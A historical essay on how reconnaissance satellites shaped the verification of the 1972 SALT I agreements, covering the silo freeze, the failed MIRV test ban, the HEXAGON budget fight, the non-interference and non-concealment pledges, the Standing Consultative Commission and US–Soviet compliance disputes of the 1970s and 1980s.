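*CORONA Intelligence Value Statement for CIA Backup to the NRO Budget Book* (1970), a CIA memo, reports that American satellites found 215 new silos in the Soviet ICBM complexes between March 1969 and March 1970, 169 of them by CORONA. Analysts could also tell which missile each silo was for, and counted 48 for the SS-9, 138 for the SS-11 and 29 for the SS-13. They found another 65 SS-11 silos at two complexes for shorter-range missiles, where a search of the known ICBM fields alone would have missed them.

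CORONA also spotted a new group of SS-9 silos at Tyuratam, a missile test range. A test silo can look much like an operational one, so a state might have built extra launchers at a range and called them training equipment. One of the agreed statements of 1972 closed this loophole by barring any significant increase in test and training launchers.

A freeze suited satellite evidence because American analysts could check it by comparing photographs of the same site over time, without a Soviet declaration. Suppose they had overlooked five Soviet silos in 1972. Under a numerical ceiling, the Soviet Union could then have exceeded the limit by five without their knowing. Under a freeze, those five silos were legal anyway, and a new one begun in 1973 would still have appeared as fresh digging where earlier photographs showed none.

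The freeze still required a good set of photographs from the summer of 1972. Without them, nobody could have distinguished a silo begun legally in June from one begun illegally in August. The submarine ceilings were harder to manage because they allowed growth, so both governments had to accept a starting number. In the protocol, the Soviet Union agreed to a starting level of 740 launchers without publishing a list of submarines to support it.

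### The MIRV test ban

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone, but a new weapon needs flight tests, and those are hard to hide. If neither side could test MIRVs, neither would be confident enough to rely on them in a war. In 1969 American officials therefore considered banning MIRV tests, with supporting bans on releasing several objects in space and on manoeuvring there.

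A MIRVed missile carries its warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, which releases them one at a time, turning and adjusting its course between releases. American reconnaissance satellites released their film capsules in a similar way, so a ban on releasing several objects in space would have outlawed the satellites that the United States needed to check the rest of the agreement.

On 29 September the senior officials asked for a definition that would prohibit MIRV tests without restricting the satellites. A week later Colonel Lew Allen, director of the NRO's staff, reported that his office had tried to write one and failed. His memo, *Impact of Collateral MIRV Test Bans on Satellite Intelligence Collection Systems* (National Reconnaissance Office, 1969), notes that CORONA and GAMBIT each carried two capsules. HEXAGON, the large new satellite that was to replace CORONA, would carry four for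 its main film and a smaller one for mapping.

Allen went through the features that an outside observer might use to tell a film capsule from a warhead:

- **Timing.** A satellite normally released about one capsule a week, while a MIRVed missile releases its warheads within minutes. But the NRO could bring capsules down much faster than that, and it wanted to keep the option.
- **Drag.** Engineers describe how well an object keeps its speed in the atmosphere by its "beta", its weight divided by the product of its frontal area and its drag coefficient. Film capsules had a low beta and slowed down high in the atmosphere, whereas missile warheads usually had a high one and came down fast. A state could, however, test a MIRV system with reentry vehicles of almost any beta.
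- **Weight.** Film capsules weighed between about 110 and 360 kg. A test vehicle could weigh the same.
- **Propulsion.** Each capsule had a small rocket to push it out of orbit, and American analysts understood that a possible MIRV design also gave each warhead its own rocket.
- **Radio signals.** Capsules transmitted data on their own condition and a tracking signal, but nothing that revealed whether there was film inside.

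Allen added that even very detailed knowledge of the reentry vehicle would reveal little about its release mechanism, the part that made a MIRV possible. He concluded that none of these features was distinctive enough for a verifiable ban.

The features did differ in normal use, but Allen argued that a cheat could make a warhead test look like a film drop, so a legal definition had to cover disguised tests too. A ban on manoeuvring in space caused a lesser problem of the same kind. CORONA and GAMBIT fired small engines to offset drag from the thin upper air and to keep the lowest point of their orbits over the right latitudes. Without this, they would have had to fly higher and take poorer pictures.

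His argument is good evidence that nobody could write a rule about objects in space without loopholes, but weaker evidence that the Soviet Union could have developed a dependable MIRV in secret. American ships, aircraft and ground stations were already following Soviet test flights, and several warheads coming down together would have been easy to spot. Dropping test vehicles from orbit a week apart might have tested the release mechanism, but it would have been poor practice for delivering several warheads to distant targets within minutes. The NRO was also protecting its own satellites. The Space Review describes a memo of 7 October in which Captain John Meceda, who followed the talks for the NRO, pointed out that the Soviets could challenge the first HEXAGON flight if a change in the number of capsules counted as suspicious.

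Officials had objections to a test ban besides the problem of definitions. At the September meeting Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked, "Why don't we want a test ban?" David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that it would stop the United States but not the Soviet Union, because Congress would never pay for secret tests and the Soviet leaders faced no such restriction. His argument assumed that the Soviets could conduct secret tests without being detected, which the verification experts were supposed to determine.

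The United States was also the only side with MIRVs. It had begun flight-testing them in August 1968, and it deployed its first Minuteman III missiles, which carried them, in June 1970. MIRVs gave the United States a lead in warheads while the Soviet Union was overtaking it in missiles, and they were a way to overwhelm a Soviet ABM system if the talks on defences failed. A ban on further tests would have left the United States with a largely tested weapon and the Soviet Union without one.

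When the delegations discussed a MIRV ban in the spring of 1970, each proposed terms that the other would not accept. The Americans proposed to ban both testing and deployment but insisted on inspectors, whom the Soviet government had refused for more than 20 years. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let them catch up technically, and the Americans would have had no way to check the production ban inside factories. The historian Kieninger (2016) calls the American policy the "MIRV-Mistake" in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*.

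Allen's memo explains why one kind of ban was hard to draft. It cannot explain by itself why MIRVs remained unrestricted, because the Americans never found out whether the Soviets would accept a test ban without inspectors. Satellites still could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so later treaties needed special counting rules.

### HEXAGON and the cost of monitoring

Monitoring a freeze meant repeatedly searching the whole Soviet Union for new digging. HEXAGON, designed to cover as much ground as CORONA with the sharpness of the early GAMBIT, was well suited to this. According to an official National Reconnaissance Office history of the programme, the goal for one mission was to take stereo photographs of 20 million square miles (about 52 million square kilometres), more than twice the area of the Soviet Union.

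But HEXAGON was expensive, and in the spring of 1969 it was competing for money with the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a planned Air Force space station whose crew would have taken very detailed photographs of selected places. On 9 April Nixon cancelled HEXAGON at the urging of his budget director, Robert Mayo. The head of the CIA, Richard Helms, got a two-week delay, and he and Packard asked for the decision to be reversed. According to Day's *The hour of the wolf*, their main argument at this point seems to have been that arms control required a satellite that could search large areas, and the crewed station, like GAMBIT, could photograph only small ones.

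Roland Inlow, a CIA official who had helped to prepare for the talks, supplied papers showing that the American proposals assumed large-scale search photography from HEXAGON. Mayo changed his mind on 21 April, and on 10 June the administration cancelled the space station instead. Arms control was not the only reason for the choice. The station was also late and over budget, and studies had found that it might blur its own pictures. When the Budget Bureau tried to cancel HEXAGON again that November, the intelligence agencies answered that they needed it more than ever now that the talks had begun.

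HEXAGON did not fly until June 1971. Planners at the National Reconnaissance Office had designed each mission to meet the search requirements for three months, and they expected to launch four or five a year. In October 1969 the CIA asked what it would cost to monitor three of the American negotiating options. In reply, Allen (1969), in *Additive NRP Costs Associated with Monitoring SALT Option III, IV or V*, gave the extra cost per year over five years for an average case and a worst case.

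| Satellite | Missions a year already planned | Average case | Worst case | Extra cost a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAGON (search) | 4 | 4 | 6 | $96 million |
| GAMBIT (close-up) | 4 | 4 | 6 | $48 million |
| Small signals satellites | 2 | 3 | 6 | $28 million |

The average case included only one extra satellite a year, a small signals satellite costing $8 million. Allen explained that the officials studying verification had asked for much more photographic coverage mainly because they had misunderstood how much the existing plan provided.

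Only two requirements went beyond that plan. The officials wanted GAMBIT photographs of naval weapons every two months, which meant six GAMBITs a year instead of four. This would sometimes have put a GAMBIT and a HEXAGON in orbit at the same time, and the ground stations could not control both without new equipment.

The other requirement was to look for ABM launchers that could move over land. Officials asked for double coverage of built-up areas every six months. Allen calculated that this would take eight HEXAGONs a year if it meant a complete set of photographs every three months, but only six if the two sets could be taken at any time within each six months, because the NRO could choose the dates more freely. At about $48 million for each added mission, the stricter reading would have cost another $96 million a year. Allen called his estimate a "very quick look", and to keep the figure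 down, as the CIA had asked, he left out the backup satellites that an earlier estimate had included.

The NRO never made the extra launches. It flew three HEXAGONs in each of 1972 and 1973, two in each of the next two years and one a year after that. GAMBIT launches fell from four in 1972 to two by 1975. Engineers kept improving the satellites and their missions grew longer, so fewer launches did not mean less surveillance. The ABM Treaty prohibited land-mobile ABM systems, the weapon behind the worst-case HEXAGON figure, but the government evidently decided that it could do without the additional searches.

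### Warnings from the reconnaissance office

The NRO's planners thought they could monitor most of a treaty with the satellites they already had on order, but its officers worried that other officials expected too much. In January 1971 one officer wrote that Major Harold Coyle, who represented the NRO in the verification group, needed to "temper the optimism" about its systems that everyone seemed to share. In February Coyle reported that other agencies had been speaking for the NRO about what satellites could verify, and the NRO asked to be made a formal consultant to the officials drafting the studies.

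Coyle's office expected that searching a large area for mobile ICBMs would add a heavy burden to its normal work. The office had an interest in being consulted, but its concern had some basis. In April 1972 the NRO gave the committee that chose satellite targets a computer simulation of photographic missions through 1975. It showed that, with no increase in launches, monitoring an agreement might in some circumstances reduce the coverage of other targets.

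Anti-aircraft missiles worried Allen more. By August 1972 he was a major general in charge of the NRO's development office in Los Angeles, and he wrote that identifying an ABM "masquerading" as an anti-aircraft missile would be difficult. The Soviets would by definition conceal such a programme. They could also test without telemetry and give the Americans no grounds to protest, because routine anti-aircraft tests often had none. Photographs would help little unless they showed special buildings for nuclear warheads.

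The optimists were right about silos and ABM sites, where satellites only had to detect large construction projects. The NRO doubted that satellites could show what a weapon could do or where a vehicle had gone. The negotiators had postponed the problem of mobile ICBMs, but they had written a ban for anti-aircraft missiles that photographs alone could not verify.

### NASA's open satellite

Secrecy created another problem, because an American president could not publicly accuse the Soviet Union of cheating without revealing photographs that the government did not admit to having. On 14 May 1969 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, proposed that NASA help develop an open satellite solely to verify arms agreements, and that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency interpret its pictures. The pictures had to be clear enough for the public to understand but not so clear that they revealed what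 the secret satellites could do.

In *Background Material for ExCom Meeting of August 7*, Naka (1969) sent senior officials an NRO paper that described three ways to run such a system. The two countries could operate one satellite jointly, coordinate two programmes as they did with weather satellites, or each build their own. The NRO expected the Soviets to propose a resolution of between 2 and 10 m, roughly the range that CORONA had covered from its first cameras to its last. Pictures at that resolution could have shown a new silo complex, but not whether a silo a few metres wide had grown by 15%.

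The open satellite might also have served as cover for the secret ones. If a secret HEXAGON satellite photographed a violation, the government could photograph the same place with the open satellite and use the open satellite's pictures to make its accusation. On 5 May, nine days before NASA sent its paper, Allen (1969) mentioned "our proposal" for an overt programme that would provide "the full facade and cover". His note suggests that the NRO contributed to the idea, although NASA had its own reasons to promote it, as it was looking for work to follow the Moon landings.

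On the day NASA submitted its proposal, the committee preparing the American position approved a State Department plan to rely on the existing satellites and passed NASA's idea to another committee for later study. In July, according to The Space Review's *The National Aeronautics and Space and Arms Control Administration (NASACA)?*, Pentagon officials realised with some embarrassment that NASA was still waiting for a reply, and decided somebody should call to apologise. Historians do not know exactly why officials rejected the proposal. Naka's papers record that a Pentagon analyst saw both advantages and political dangers in an open satellite, and thought it was too early to discuss the idea.

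The State Department's plan alarmed the NRO more than NASA's did because it included telling the Soviet government that "national means of verification" meant reconnaissance satellites. The NRO warned that this admission would be irreversible and might force countries that had quietly tolerated the satellites to object. It might also give the Soviets a new reason to hide their most sensitive sites and develop ways of disabling the satellites.

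## The 1972 pledges not to interfere and not to conceal

An agreement that relied on satellites had to protect them, and the NRO wanted this done without anyone admitting that the satellites existed. The negotiators did this in Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement. The two articles, reprinted in collections such as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, differ only in the name of the agreement.

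Each article has three paragraphs. In the first, each side agrees to check compliance using the national technical means "at its disposal", in a manner "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". In the second, it promises not to interfere with the other side's means when they are used that way. In the third, it promises not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", though neither side has to change its current building practices.

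### Lawful use and the interpretive statement

The first paragraph excluded spy flights. A state owns its airspace under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main agreement on civil aviation, so a U-2 flight over Soviet territory would have been illegal and the treaty would not have protected it. The position of satellites was less clear, because Soviet diplomats had stopped objecting to them but had never accepted that they were legal. In March 1972 Major Coyle of the National Reconnaissance Office wrote in *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* that the delegations had not specifically discussed which systems counted as national means or which principles of law were "generally recognized".

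American officials had planned to fill the gap with an "interpretive statement" that the first paragraph did not require either side to change how it was already using its national technical means. The United States would make the statement alone, but working-level Soviet officials had agreed to stay silent in response, and the United States could later have treated that silence as consent.

On 2 February 1972 the Soviet side changed its position. If the Americans made their statement, it would reply that Article XII was adequate as it stood and that both sides should use their national means in accordance with international law. It would add that no clarification was needed if American practice was legal. This was worse for the United States than silence, because the official record would contain a Soviet remark that left open whether American satellites were legal.

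The American agencies disagreed about what to do next. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a joint statement that current practices were legal, but would accept an American one if the Soviets stayed silent. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted a formal statement for the record. The State Department, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency preferred to say nothing about legality. Coyle noted the fear that without a statement the Soviets might later challenge American satellites or ground stations in third countries. These stations intercepted telemetry from Soviet missile tests from around the edge of the Soviet Union.

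Coyle expected the National Security Council to decide within days. The article's wording did not change, but the Department of State repeated the phrase from the planned statement in its 10 June letter submitting the agreements to Nixon, writing that the first paragraph "does not require changes from current operating practices and procedures". Congress therefore received the American interpretation, which did not bind the Soviet Union.

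Harris thought this gap was dangerous. In his 1976 draft, he pointed out that Soviet lawyers had long distinguished peaceful observation from espionage, so Moscow could accuse a particular satellite of espionage whenever that suited it. He also asked at what resolution observation would become espionage. The best American satellite photographs then had a resolution of about 15 cm, while American intelligence estimated that the best Soviet ones had a resolution of about 90 cm. If that difference became public, the Soviet government might feel obliged to object.

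Others replied that both countries' satellites had flown undisturbed for about 14 years, long enough for the practice to become customary law. The draft rejects this because the Soviets had never agreed to a rule allowing espionage from space. But it also quotes a Soviet specialist, G. A. Trofimenko, who wrote in 1974 that verification by national means was meant to rely mainly on satellites. Moscow could still have used the loophole, but only by contradicting what its own experts were publishing.

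### Interference and the anti-satellite tests

The promise not to interfere mattered because the Soviet Union was developing an anti-satellite weapon. In October 1970, a year into the talks, it ran a series of tests with three spacecraft, Kosmos 373, 374 and 375, which the press reported. The following month, a rocket fault left a new American missile-warning satellite in the wrong orbit. According to The Space Review, the two events seem to have led to French press reports that someone had interfered with an American satellite. The NRO had no sign of interference with its own satellites.

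The reports alarmed NATO, where some feared that a SALT agreement might not contain a specific ban on interference. The NRO was more worried that NATO was discussing the agency's satellites at all. In early 1971 the NRO asked the CIA to remind American diplomats of the rules on what they could say.

Both delegations already wanted some protection for their satellites. An American paper of September 1968 made non-interference an aim before the talks began, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Impact of SALT Ratification on NRP*, a set of notes for an interagency meeting. By December 1970, Soviet negotiators had shown in informal discussions that they wanted to protect their satellites too. Coyle's notes from that round record an "implied 'understanding'" that neither side would interfere.

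The Department of State's letter gives only one example of what the second paragraph prohibits, interference with an orbiting satellite that a party uses to verify the treaty. The paragraph does not mention weapons that could be used for such interference. On a plain reading, a state could keep testing interceptors against its own target satellites, because this did not obstruct anyone's monitoring. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in space and the Outer Space Treaty prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit, but neither prohibited non-nuclear interceptors. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting a precedent by accepting national technical means and banning interference with them, but they see the lack of a ban on anti-satellite weapons as a gap.

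The protection also applied only to the work of verifying the agreements, and the satellites had other uses. During the 1973 Middle East war, according to Harris's draft, American satellites supplied information on the positions of Syrian anti-aircraft missiles within two hours. Harris warned that the Soviets might claim a right to interfere with a satellite while it was doing such work. This argument could at most excuse jamming that stopped when the satellite moved on, because destroying the satellite would also end its verification work.

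Secrecy could make even suspected interference hard to raise. A Soviet ABM radar near Moscow once illuminated a low-flying American signals satellite, which might have counted as interference. The State Department wanted to protest, but the NRO did not, because a protest would have revealed that the satellite had collected data from the radar.

### Deliberate concealment and current practices

The third paragraph prohibits only concealment that is deliberate, impedes verification by national technical means, and hides something that bears on compliance with the agreement. Camouflaging a new ICBM silo would clearly break the promise, but hiding work on a new warhead would not, because the Interim Agreement did not limit warheads. Harris concluded that the agreements could be read as accepting deception about everything they did not cover.

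The exception for current practices of "construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul" closely follows the Soviet position of late 1970. Coyle's notes describe an understanding that neither side would conceal things in ways that departed from its established building practices. Without the exception, a government might have had to remove the roofs from its shipyards. The National Reconnaissance Office's undated *Background Paper on Arms Control Satellites* mentions two Soviet practices that hampered American photography: loading missiles into silos at night and using solid covers at submarine yards.

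Harris also gives the example of OMEGA, a Soviet security system that included satellite warnings and was already in use by May 1972. When the first HEXAGON satellite flew in 1971, American eavesdroppers found that the Soviets had quickly entered the width of the strip it would photograph into the system. Warned sites could stop sensitive work before a satellite passed overhead, and Harris believed the treaty let them keep doing this.

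Still, the exception could help a monitoring state, because it used past practice as the standard. American analysts had years of photographs showing how the Soviets built silos. If a crew had dug ten silos in the open and then put a cover over the eleventh, the United States could have asked about the change without proving what was underneath. The standard helped less with activities the Soviets had always done indoors.

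Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA missile specialist who took part in the negotiations, thought it had been wise not to define deliberate concealment more precisely. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in its *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that exact limits can encourage the other side to design around them, while general language leaves more room to challenge its conduct. A detailed definition would also have shown the Soviets what American intelligence relied on. If the United States had listed the telemetry channels it needed, for example, the Soviets would have learned which ones it could intercept.

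### Secrecy and the missing definition

American negotiators worked under a similar restriction. In July 1969 the CIA's director told the delegation to keep the Soviets unsure how much the United States knew about their forces. According to notes from the Department of the Air Force, the delegates were to let the Soviets speak first about Soviet weapons, and to mention American intelligence only when the Soviets certainly knew the United States had it, such as photographs of missiles on parade. The delegation was allowed to say that "national means" included satellites, but the two sides tacitly settled on the vaguer term "national technical means of verification".

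The administration also had to get the agreements through Congress, which would want to know how the government could verify them. Officials met at the State Department on 20 October 1971 to discuss how to explain this without exposing the satellites. About 100 members of Congress had already received some kind of briefing, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *NSAM 156 Working Group Meeting* (1971), and those present expected that this "club" would have to grow. Richard Durham of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought the government might have to reveal its national means to win approval, but the others disagreed.

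Leaving "national technical means" (NTM) undefined had practical advantages. The United States could claim protection for any of its reconnaissance satellites, including types not yet built, and neither government had to tell the other what it was flying. The undated National Reconnaissance Office paper warns that publicly dedicating one satellite to checking arms agreements would leave the others outside the "NTM umbrella", where the Soviets might feel justified in interfering with them.

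The drawback was uncertainty about what the treaty protected. According to a later National Reconnaissance Office summary of work on breakout, meaning a rapid move beyond the agreed limits, nobody had defined the allowable means, and an interpretation by one side alone carried no weight. The term "national technical means" also appeared in the rules on radars. The parties agreed not to build large phased-array radars outside the permitted places if their "potential", the average power in watts multiplied by the antenna area in square metres, was above three million, except for radars that tracked objects in space or served as national technical means. A government could therefore defend a suspicious radar by saying it was for verification, and the treaty provided no way to test that claim.

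### The Standing Consultative Commission

The agreements left so much undefined that the two governments needed a forum to argue about what their terms meant. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent US–Soviet body that also dealt with the Interim Agreement. The idea dated from the first round of talks in 1969. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), both sides thought problems would inevitably arise and that a permanent forum would make an agreement more likely to last.

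The two governments set up the Commission on 21 December 1972. The U.S. SALT Delegation's *Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) contains a record of a conversation three days earlier, in which Graybeal and a Soviet official, V. V. Smolin, discussed a compromise draft of the Commission's regulations. The regulations took effect on 30 May 1973, when the first session opened. The Commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could ask for extra sessions.

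Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy, an executive secretary and as many advisers as it wanted. In 1976 Graybeal was the US commissioner and Brigadier General Frank Serio was his deputy. General G. I. Ustinov was the Soviet commissioner, with Viktor Karpov as his deputy. A senior intelligence officer advised the American delegation on protecting secrets. The Commission had no neutral members, so it could settle a question only if both governments agreed.

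Either side could raise a possible violation, or an "ambiguous" situation that might turn out to be legal, and present what its satellites had found. The other side could offer an explanation but did not have to supply any information. The commissioners also worked out how to dismantle surplus weapons, and could discuss amendments and further limits on strategic arms.

Article XIII separately listed "unintended interference" with national technical means. This probably made complaints easier, because a government could report that something had disturbed its satellite without accusing the other side of breaking the treaty. The government responsible could then stop interfering without admitting it had meant any harm. Article XIII had no matching item for unintended concealment, but the next agreement, SALT II, included one.

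The regulations required private proceedings, and neither commissioner could publish them without the other's consent. Graybeal told the senators that privacy let the two sides clear up a puzzling observation before outsiders concluded the agreements were collapsing. He also said the American negotiators had made clear that the rule did not stop their government from publishing the results if it judged that to be in the national interest. His successor, Robert Buchheim, acknowledged that secrecy conflicted with the American preference for openness, but said the executive branch had told the relevant congressional committees about any specific understandings.

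The private setting also partly protected intelligence sources. The Soviets could still learn something from any American question, even if it was only that the United States had noticed a certain site. Graybeal said he knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had stopped the United States from raising a compliance issue and defending its position. But he warned that the Soviets must not be allowed to use the Commission to find out how good American intelligence was.

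### Could the pledges deter a cheat?

A government that meant to comply had to give up little to keep either pledge. Both countries had satellites they wanted to keep, and the exception for current practices meant they did not have to rebuild their factories and shipyards. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the pledges prevented monitoring from getting worse without giving the other side much new access, so they did not raise the same security problem as inspectors. They still had some drawbacks for Moscow. Graybeal described secrecy as a national asset for which the Soviets expected something in return, and the United States could still use its satellites' protected flights to find targets.

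Because the pledge not to conceal was easy to keep, a breach would be evidence of cheating. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that a state is secretly building extra silos, and that a cheating state would conceal its construction sites 60% of the time. If there is no pledge and honest states also conceal their sites 40% of the time, out of ordinary military secrecy, then discovering concealment raises the chance of cheating only to about 7%. If the pledge reduces concealment by honest states to 5%, the same discovery raises it to about 39%. The pledge can therefore be useful even if it has no effect on cheating states, because it leads honest states to conceal less. It doesn't make concealment that the exception allows stronger evidence of cheating, since honest states have no reason to give that up.

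Critics doubted that the Soviet Union would feel bound by these pledges. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* calls the verification and enforcement process "already questionable" and points to signs that the Soviets were finding ways to hinder American monitoring. The pledges could not physically stop a government from shooting down a satellite or covering a silo. The argument for them is that such acts would warn the other side. This argument is strongest when the breach is obvious and the forbidden weapon takes a long time to build.

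If the Soviets had attacked a HEXAGON search satellite, they would have gained a few months of secrecy and given the Americans a strong reason to look harder. HEXAGON flights were few enough that losing one could have left a gap of months. In May 1972 American officials considered what to do if the next one was badly delayed or failed, and decided the best remedy would be to bring a GAMBIT launch forward from August to July. The GAMBIT flight would not have replaced HEXAGON's search for new sites, but silos took so long to build that a later HEXAGON would probably have photographed a new one before it was finished.

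This reasoning fails if nobody can tell an attack from an accident. Satellites often broke down, and the French reports of 1970 showed how easily people could mistake a failure for sabotage. A careful attacker could exploit the same confusion to pass off sabotage as a failure. In the draft, Harris worried that weak lasers, deceptive jamming and false data might degrade a satellite without its owner realising why. The draft also described "creeping violationism", in which each step was too small to justify a crisis and, if the United States did not protest, became the starting point for the next.

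Either side could legally respond to a serious breach by withdrawing from the ABM Treaty or the Interim Agreement on six months' notice, if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". Withdrawal was a credible response to the destruction of a satellite, but hardly to a smaller breach such as covering a shipyard with a tarpaulin. For smaller breaches, a government could complain in the Commission, build up its own forces within the limits or threaten to abandon the next round of talks.

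Graybeal did not think the Soviets would sign an agreement they planned to break, though he expected them to press it to its limits. He said a secret programme would risk detection, cost more, take longer and produce a less reliable weapon, because its designers could not test it properly. He thought one of the best deterrents to cheating was Soviet uncertainty about what American intelligence could see. But he added that the United States had to be willing to raise suspicious activities with the Soviets as soon as it had its facts straight, because delay could encourage them to push further.

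## Disputes over compliance, 1972–1989

The Standing Consultative Commission first took up possible violations in January 1975, at a special session that the United States had requested. Over the next few years the United States raised eight issues about Soviet compliance with SALT I, and the Soviet Union raised six about American compliance. A State Department report of July 1979, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published with Graybeal's testimony, describes these issues. The Carter administration was then trying to persuade the Senate to approve SALT II, the next agreement, so it had a motive to make the compliance record look good. But the report's facts mostly agree with an earlier Defense Department paper. The White House official Connor returned that paper with President Ford's comment that it "may answer responsible critics" (Connor 1976, *SALT Compliance*).

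### Covers over missile silos

The Soviet complaint that Graybeal took most seriously was about shelters over American silos. In 1973 the United States began strengthening its Minuteman silos, and crews put up prefabricated shelters to protect fresh concrete and welds from the weather. Earlier shelters had covered 28 or 65 square metres, but the new ones covered about 250. Four to twelve silos were covered at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The shelters hid the work from Soviet satellites. The Soviet Union complained through diplomats in 1973, and in the Commission in January 1975, that this was deliberate concealment.

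The Americans answered that the shelters were only for protection from the weather. That was probably true, since the United States had used smaller ones since 1962, but the Soviet complaint was still reasonable because the 1972 exception for current building practices hardly covered a shelter almost four times the size of any used before. Soviet negotiators later added that the shelters made it harder to tell a silo for the single-warhead Minuteman II from one for the three-warhead Minuteman III.

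The shelters stayed up for at most four weeks at a time. In early 1977 the United States cut their size by almost half, but the Soviets said that even the smaller ones hindered their satellites. The Americans stopped using them in May 1979. SALT II, signed the next month, prohibited shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification, which settled the dispute after six years.

The Americans had similar complaints. During 1974 they saw much more concealment around Soviet strategic weapons. In the Commission they cited activities at missile test ranges, a cover over equipment at an ABM range, and covers over sections of submarine hull. The Soviets replied that none of this broke the agreements and that American shipyards used covers too. By April 1975 analysts thought some of the practices had stopped and concealment was no longer spreading, so the United States dropped the subject. In early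 1977 the Americans saw a large net over a test silo the Soviets were converting. The Soviets said the Interim Agreement did not apply to it, but they took the net down.

### New silos and a larger missile

In early 1973 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building silos of a new design at its ICBM fields. If the silos were for missiles, they violated the freeze on new launchers. Nixon raised the issue with Brezhnev that June, and the Soviet government replied that the silos were protected control posts for launching missiles from other silos. The Defense Department estimated that the Soviets might eventually build about 150 of them, or 9% of their permitted ICBM launchers.

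American analysts came to accept the Soviet explanation, but they found nothing in the design that would prevent the Soviets from converting the silos into launchers later. The United States had discovered the construction within months, but it then took almost four years to be satisfied about its purpose and did not close the matter until early 1977. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued in 1978 that the silos looked suspiciously like missile silos, with similar doors and suspension equipment, but it also thought it implausible that the Soviets would risk installing 150 illegal missiles that the Americans were bound to notice.

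The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 missile in April 1973 and began putting it in place of the SS-11. The new missile had about 50% more volume (roughly 100 cubic metres against 69), but the Soviets had kept the enlargement of their silos within the agreed 10–15%. When the Americans complained in early 1975, the Soviets answered that the Interim Agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that they had never accepted the American definition of a heavy missile. Graybeal thought they had refused it in 1972 because they already knew how big the SS-19 would be. This dispute probably mattered more to the military balance than any other of the 1970s. Better satellites would not have helped, because analysts had already identified the missile and the agreement allowed it.

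American counts of launchers were good but not exact. Each Soviet submarine launcher above 740 had to replace an old launcher, which the Soviets had to dismantle within four months of the new submarine's first sea trial. Before one Commission session in 1975, the CIA expected the Soviets to report six launchers above 740. They reported 23, and analysts checked the figure and found it correct. The CIA's error of 17 launchers was about 2% of the submarine force. The Soviets had broken no rule at that point, because they had already begun dismantling 34 old launchers.

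In early 1976 the Soviets missed the deadline for dismantling 41 of the 51 launchers then due, and admitted it before the Americans could complain. Graybeal called this the only clear violation he knew of. It broke the Commission's dismantling procedures, but he did not believe the Soviets ever had more working launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed.

### Air-defence radars "in an ABM mode"

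The Defense Department's paper singled out one Soviet activity of the early 1970s as debatable under the treaty's ban on testing anti-aircraft missiles "in an ABM mode". It involved the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile that some American officials had long suspected. During 1973 American intelligence picked up a radar signal like the SA-5's during Soviet ballistic missile tests. In April 1974 analysts linked the signal to missiles in flight and reentering the atmosphere. By early 1975 they were reasonably confident that an SA-5 radar was tracking the missiles.

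The United States raised the matter in the Commission in February 1975, and the signal stopped by the end of the month. In the spring the Soviets denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and said that the treaty did not limit radars used as range instruments, which measure a missile's path during a test. The United States had itself exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation from its 1972 list of suspicious tests.

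The Defense Department doubted the Soviet explanation because other Soviet radars could have measured the missiles' paths at least as well. It also thought the sudden halt counted against the Soviets, but this argument is weak. A government with other suitable radars could easily give up an innocent practice to end a dispute, and a guilty one might already have collected the data it wanted. The State Department pointed out that making the SA-5 able to stop ballistic missiles would have required many more tests, of a different kind, and visible changes to the rest of the system, and American intelligence had seen neither. The complaint led the Soviets to stop the activity, but its purpose remained unresolved.

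Another radar dispute began in October 1975, when the Soviets installed an ABM radar on the Kamchatka peninsula, where their test missiles came down. The treaty allowed such radars at existing ABM test ranges. In 1972 the Americans had given the Soviets a list of those ranges that left out Kamchatka, and the Soviets had neither confirmed nor corrected it. They now said Kamchatka had been a range all along. An older ABM radar there was evidence for this, so the United States accepted the claim in return for a Soviet statement that there were only two such ranges in the country.

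### Suspected blinding and jamming of satellites

In October and November 1975 an American early-warning satellite detected several intense events in different parts of the Soviet Union. The press reported that the Soviets might be using lasers to blind American satellites, which would have broken the pledge not to interfere. Analysts concluded that the events were large fires at broken natural gas pipelines. The fires were local and had not reduced the satellite's ability to detect a missile launch.

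The United States did not raise the matter in the Commission, so the Soviets never had to answer it there. The Defense Department admitted that the government might have encouraged rumours by keeping the facts of compliance cases within a small group. Newspapers kept reporting the blinding as a Soviet violation until officials explained the fires.

A later accusation is harder to assess. In June 1984 the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* repeated newspaper reports that the Soviets were jamming American satellites that monitored missile tests. According to these reports, the jamming began after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, and it coincided with the tests so precisely that intelligence experts considered it deliberate. Deliberate jamming would clearly have breached the pledge. But the paper cited unnamed officials, included no Soviet reply, and used the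 story to argue for testing an American anti-satellite weapon.

By February 1985 the Reagan administration was publicising Soviet violations, but the list it sent to Congress that month did not include jamming. The administration also told Congress that it was keeping some compliance issues secret, so jamming may have been one of them.

### Encrypted telemetry

Telemetry became more important as negotiators tried to limit what missiles could do, because it helped analysts estimate a missile's weight, range and payload. According to the Heritage Foundation's 1978 paper, American analysts decoded telemetry from the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile, and concluded that it had flown with about 900 kg of ballast. A photograph of the missile could not have shown this. If the Soviets replaced the ballast with fuel, the missile might reach the United States.

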